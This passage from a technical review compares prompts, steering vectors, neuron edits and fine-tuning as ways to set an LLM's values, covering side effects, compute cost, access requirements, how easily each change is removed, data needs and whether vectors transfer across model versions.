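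The loss of relevance would probably be smaller when steering values. AxBench-style tasks require a concept to appear even where it has nothing to do with the instruction, so a strong effect almost inevitably pulls the answer off topic. But a question about whether to take a risky job already involves security, so an answer can favour security and stay relevant. This reasoning doesn't apply to the losses in fluency, ability and safety.

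Weak steering occasionally improved MMLU scores. Reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular concept being steered rather than from any slight disturbance to the model. Small rises in MMLU under a value edit could have a similar cause.

### Stored changes and changes applied on every run

The methods also differ in what they require from whoever runs the model.

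| | Prompt | Steering vector | Neuron edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input | Internal state | Activations or weights | Weights |
| Extra work per request | Reading the prompt | One addition per token at each steered layer | A small calculation per edited neuron and token | None once merged into the weights |
| Where the change is | In each request | In the software that runs the model, or in a bias | In that software, or in the weights if the multiplier is constant | In the weights |
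| Changing the strength | Rewording | Rescaling the vector | Changing the multiplier | Retraining, or rescaling the weight change |

Steering requires little computation. Adding a vector to a stream with 3,584 coordinates takes 3,584 additions per token at each layer, while a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token. A 100-token prompt adds 100 tokens of input to process, unless the server has stored the result from an earlier request. The main practical difficulty with steering is that it needs software that gives access to the model's internals. Someone who uses a closed model through its public interface can usually change only the prompt.

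A change applied while the model runs is easy to remove or to vary between users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh relied on this to choose different values for each person and question. A change stored in the weights suits a model that should behave the same way for everyone, and it stays in place when others download the model. NeVA's edit can't be stored in the weights because it depends on the sign of each activation.

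Neither steering vectors nor fine-tuning is secure against someone who controls the model. That person can delete a steering vector, and Wu and colleagues note that continued training can undo fine-tuning. A change inside the model is harder than a system prompt to bypass for someone who can only write prompts, as the jailbreak tests of RePS show for suppressed concepts.

The amount of data matters if the value has no ready-made training set. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, a steering vector computed as a difference of averages kept much of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more of the full set of 144. The vector had a smaller effect than the other two methods, so this advantage matters mainly when examples are scarce.

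A vector or a list of neurons is specific to one set of weights, so it may not work after the model is updated. Trait directions seem to still work after a good deal of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early stages of the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus 8B generally still steered the finished, instruction-tuned models. The studies of value neurons don't report testing whether neurons found in one version of a model can be used to steer a later version.

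Steering can also help store a change in a model's weights. *VSPO* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those with higher rewards. Training cannot reinforce the wanted behaviour if none of the answers shows it. Steering produces answers that show the behaviour to different degrees, and training can then make the preferred ones more likely without the vector.
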